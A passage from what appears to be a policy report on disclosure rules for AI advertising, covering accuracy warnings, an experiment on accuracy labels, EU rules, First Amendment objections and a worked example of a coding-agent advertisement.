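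The House and Senate bills contain no rule on demonstrations, and neither does the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, introduced in August 2026. According to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Seth Magaziner, that act would make companies disclose when payments have influenced a chatbot's answers. A short rule on demonstrations might require the seller to state how many attempts came before the one shown and how much time the editing removed.

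### Warnings and labels

New York came closest to passing a general rule. On March 9, 2026, its legislature approved a bill requiring every generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its output "may be inaccurate", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), but Governor Hochul vetoed it. Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against two of the lawmakers behind the bill and several of their colleagues.

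Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She objected to applying one rule to every system regardless of context, including systems that produce art or fiction, and thought this might violate the Constitution. Clyde Vanel, a sponsor of the bill, hopes to agree on a new version with her in 2027.

ChatGPT already shows such a notice, while Grok, xAI's chatbot, has one only in its terms of service, so the bill would have changed some products more than others. The bill's larger weakness is that every product would have carried the same notice that it "may be inaccurate", whether it is right 99% or 60% of the time, so the notice would not have helped users decide which products to check more often.

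A label with an accuracy figure would help with that decision, and one experiment has tested what people do with such figures.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the "market for lemons", using American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average value. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 will keep them, so most of the cars left on sale are bad and offers fall toward $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid a fair price for them if they could identify them. The same could happen with AI if a careful developer can't prove that its product is better than a careless rival's.

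In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied the buyers in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned about 10 cents for every right answer.

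Each set of ten systems included three, six or nine bad ones, depending on the group, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A new set appeared after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. All the good systems scored about 90%. A third of the bad ones did too, like a product that does well on a benchmark but fails in real use. The other bad systems scored about 65%, so the best way to use the scores was to ignore any system with a low one.

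| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy if people pick any system | Accuracy if they pick one with a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions in groups that saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The two middle columns follow from the study's design, and the last column shows the observed results. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own, so when six systems were bad, people should have delegated only if they saw the scores. When nine were bad, they should have worked alone even with the scores. People who saw scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better systems.

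Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, and saw each system's accuracy score and the quality of its training data. Together, these were enough to identify the good system with certainty, yet people delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to the AI. They lost an average of 147 coins, the experiment's currency, compared with delegating everything. That is equivalent to about five right answers out of 30, which implies that they got only about half of the decisions they made themselves right.

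Erlei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Some participants may also have felt they were being paid to do the tasks themselves. The 58% figure comes from only 30 people, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

The 58% compares well with the other groups that faced nine bad systems, which delegated about a third of their decisions. People also got about three more answers in ten right with full information than with none. Full information increased reliance on a system that was worth relying on, though by less than it should have.

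The experiment probably exaggerates the value of a label. A system that is right 15% of the time on a two-way choice is much worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it brings an unusually large gain. The scores also appeared in the same format for all ten systems, whereas real sellers choose which scores to publish. And because prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, the results don't show whether disclosure would stop good products from leaving the market, the problem Akerlof described.

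### Two European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. They must also describe known circumstances that could make the system less accurate. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

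This duty doesn't cover most of the products people see advertised. A general chatbot or a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it makes mistakes. The instructions go to the organization that uses the system, so an employer would see how accurate its hiring software is, but a job applicant might not. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep records of their test results for regulators, but they don't have to publish them.

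The EU's directive on environmental claims is closer to a rule for advertisements. It applies from September 27, 2026, and bans a wide range of greenwashing practices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company can't call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can show recognized excellent environmental performance or explains the claim clearly in the same advertisement. Claims about future performance, such as "climate neutral by 2040", need a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly.

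The directive covers neither AI claims nor advertising aimed at businesses, which makes up a large part of AI marketing. But applying its two rules to AI claims would address weaknesses in how those claims are regulated. "AI-powered" is as vague as "eco-friendly", and a forecast that AI will soon write all code is at least as hard to check as a climate target.

A stricter EU proposal would have required companies to get independent verification of environmental claims before publishing them. Negotiations broke down in June 2025, after the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. Some opponents cited the burden on very small firms, and a similar rule for AI would probably meet the same objection.

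### Objections to mandatory disclosure

#### Compelled speech

A US law that makes a company publish information about its product regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone says, and laws rarely survive it.
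- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and most laws survive it.

Courts disagree about which test applies to which disclosure. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, companies have had more success arguing that a required statement is controversial. For example, courts have struck down warnings about cancer risks that scientists dispute.

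The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. The same argument would support disclosure of accuracy, perhaps more strongly. But Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient one and warned that xAI might still win, and the case is now on appeal.

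Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. Requiring a company to publish a model's score on a named test should therefore be easier to defend than requiring it to assess whether its marketing misleads people. A warning limited to products sold as sources of factual answers would also meet Hochul's objection about art and fiction.

A rule that requires evidence only for claims a company chooses to make is even easier to defend. In 2015 a federal appeals court reviewed an FTC order against POM Wonderful, which had advertised health benefits of its pomegranate products. According to Justia's *POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC* (2015), the court let the FTC require at least one randomized human trial for any claim about disease, but rejected a blanket requirement of two because the FTC hadn't justified it. An AI rule could likewise require good evidence,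 but the regulator would have to justify how much it requires for a particular claim.

#### Cost to small firms

POM also argued that trials could be too expensive. The court answered that a company in this position can "choose to specify a lower level of substantiation for their claims" (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2015). A startup that can't afford a controlled trial of its coding tool could advertise that 30 of 40 customers surveyed felt faster, instead of claiming that the tool makes programmers 30% faster.

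The House bill offers small and new businesses a template, expert help and three months without penalties. Exempting them completely would be a mistake, because the FTC has most often charged small and medium-sized firms with overstating what their AI can do. Workado's detector would have stayed far below 10 million users. Such a firm should test its product before making a claim, and once it has, a claim file would cost it little.

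#### Evidence that expires

A figure that companies must disclose may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. If the House bill had become law in December 2026, the FTC would have until December 2027 to write its regulations, which would apply about three months later. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 18-fold over those 15 months. If the regulations named particular benchmarks, every leading model might already pass those tests when the rules took effect.

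The regulations would be better if they set out a procedure, such as reporting the version and date and retesting whenever the model changes. The House bill requires the version and date and would have the FTC update the rules every year, but it doesn't set a schedule for new tests. Without one, an old score could understate the performance of a product that has improved or overstate the performance of one that now runs on a cheaper model.

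#### Tests that sellers can game

Sellers have more reason to train for a test once its score has to appear on a label. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues shows how quickly this could make a label useless. When nine of the ten systems were bad and a third of those had high scores, only one in four high-scoring systems was good. If every bad system had scored high, only one in ten would have been good, the same as choosing at random.

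*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes publishing how a test was designed and checked without necessarily publishing the questions in use. Withholding the questions makes it harder to train on them, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them, which is a good reason to combine labels with independent testing. The paper also favors measures taken from ordinary use, such as the share of an agent's code changes that customers keep. A seller can still inflate these measures by choosing easy customers, but can also raise them by improving the product.

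#### Warnings that put people off or go unread

A warning could lead people to reject a product that would have helped them, or it could have no effect. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argued in its *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026) that users ignore warnings they see too often, and that a voice assistant might have to repeat one before every answer. CCIA's members had an interest in defeating the bill, but researchers also expect users to ignore disclaimers that are repeated too often.

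Both problems apply mainly to general warnings. A specific figure can increase reliance as well as reduce it. For example, "right on 90 of 100 loan applications" would encourage someone who would get 55 right alone. In the experiment, the group with full information did rely on AI more. It still relied on AI too little, which is a reason to explain the figures better, perhaps by showing users how often they would do better by following the system.

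### The proposals applied to one advertisement

In an invented example, an advertisement for a coding agent called Tinker reads: "Meet Tinker, the autonomous AI software engineer. Solves 82% of real coding problems. Clears your backlog while you sleep. Next year it will run your whole codebase." A one-minute video shows Tinker fixing an online shop's payment system.

Suppose the company's records show that Tinker scored 82% on a public benchmark with five attempts at each problem and 56% with one. Customers accepted 48% of the code changes it proposed last quarter. The video shows its third attempt, which took two hours.

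None of the bills described above would change the wording of this advertisement. The House bill might make the company link to a page about the model behind Tinker. The Senate bill would let the company pay for a voluntary evaluation, if the evaluation counted as independent. New York's notice would have appeared on Tinker's own screen, not in the advertisement. The CHATBOT Act would probably not apply, because software engineers generally don't need a license in the United States. The EU's duty to declare accuracy wouldn't cover Tinker either, unless the company sold it for a high-risk use such as grading job applicants' coding tests.

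The rules that would change the wording are mostly ones that nobody has yet applied to AI advertising.

| Part of the advertisement | Rule that would change it | Possible new version |
|---|---|---|
| "Solves 82% of real coding problems" | Disclosure of test conditions, extended to advertisements | "Solves 56% of problems on a public test at the first attempt, 82% with five" |
| "Clears your backlog while you sleep" | A file of evidence for each claim | "Customers accepted 48% of the changes it proposed last quarter" |
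| "Autonomous" | An AI version of the EU's rule on vague green claims | "Works without prompts, but a developer should review its changes" |
| "Next year it will run your whole codebase" | An AI version of the EU's rule on future green claims | No forecast, or a link to a plan with targets and independent checks |
| The video | A rule on demonstrations | A caption: "Third attempt, shortened from two hours" |

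The FTC could already challenge the first two claims, since the company's own records don't support them. With a claim file, the company might catch the problem before the advertisement ran, because an employee would have to write "48%" next to "clears your backlog." This would work only if someone at the company could stop the advertisement or the company expected a regulator to read the file.

The title "AI software engineer" would still be allowed under all five rules in the table. A law like California's on car names could apply to it, but only if reasonable buyers take the title to mean that Tinker can do something it can't. Some may expect an agent that needs no supervision, while others may think of a junior employee whose work is always reviewed. The regulator would have to survey buyers to find out what they expect.
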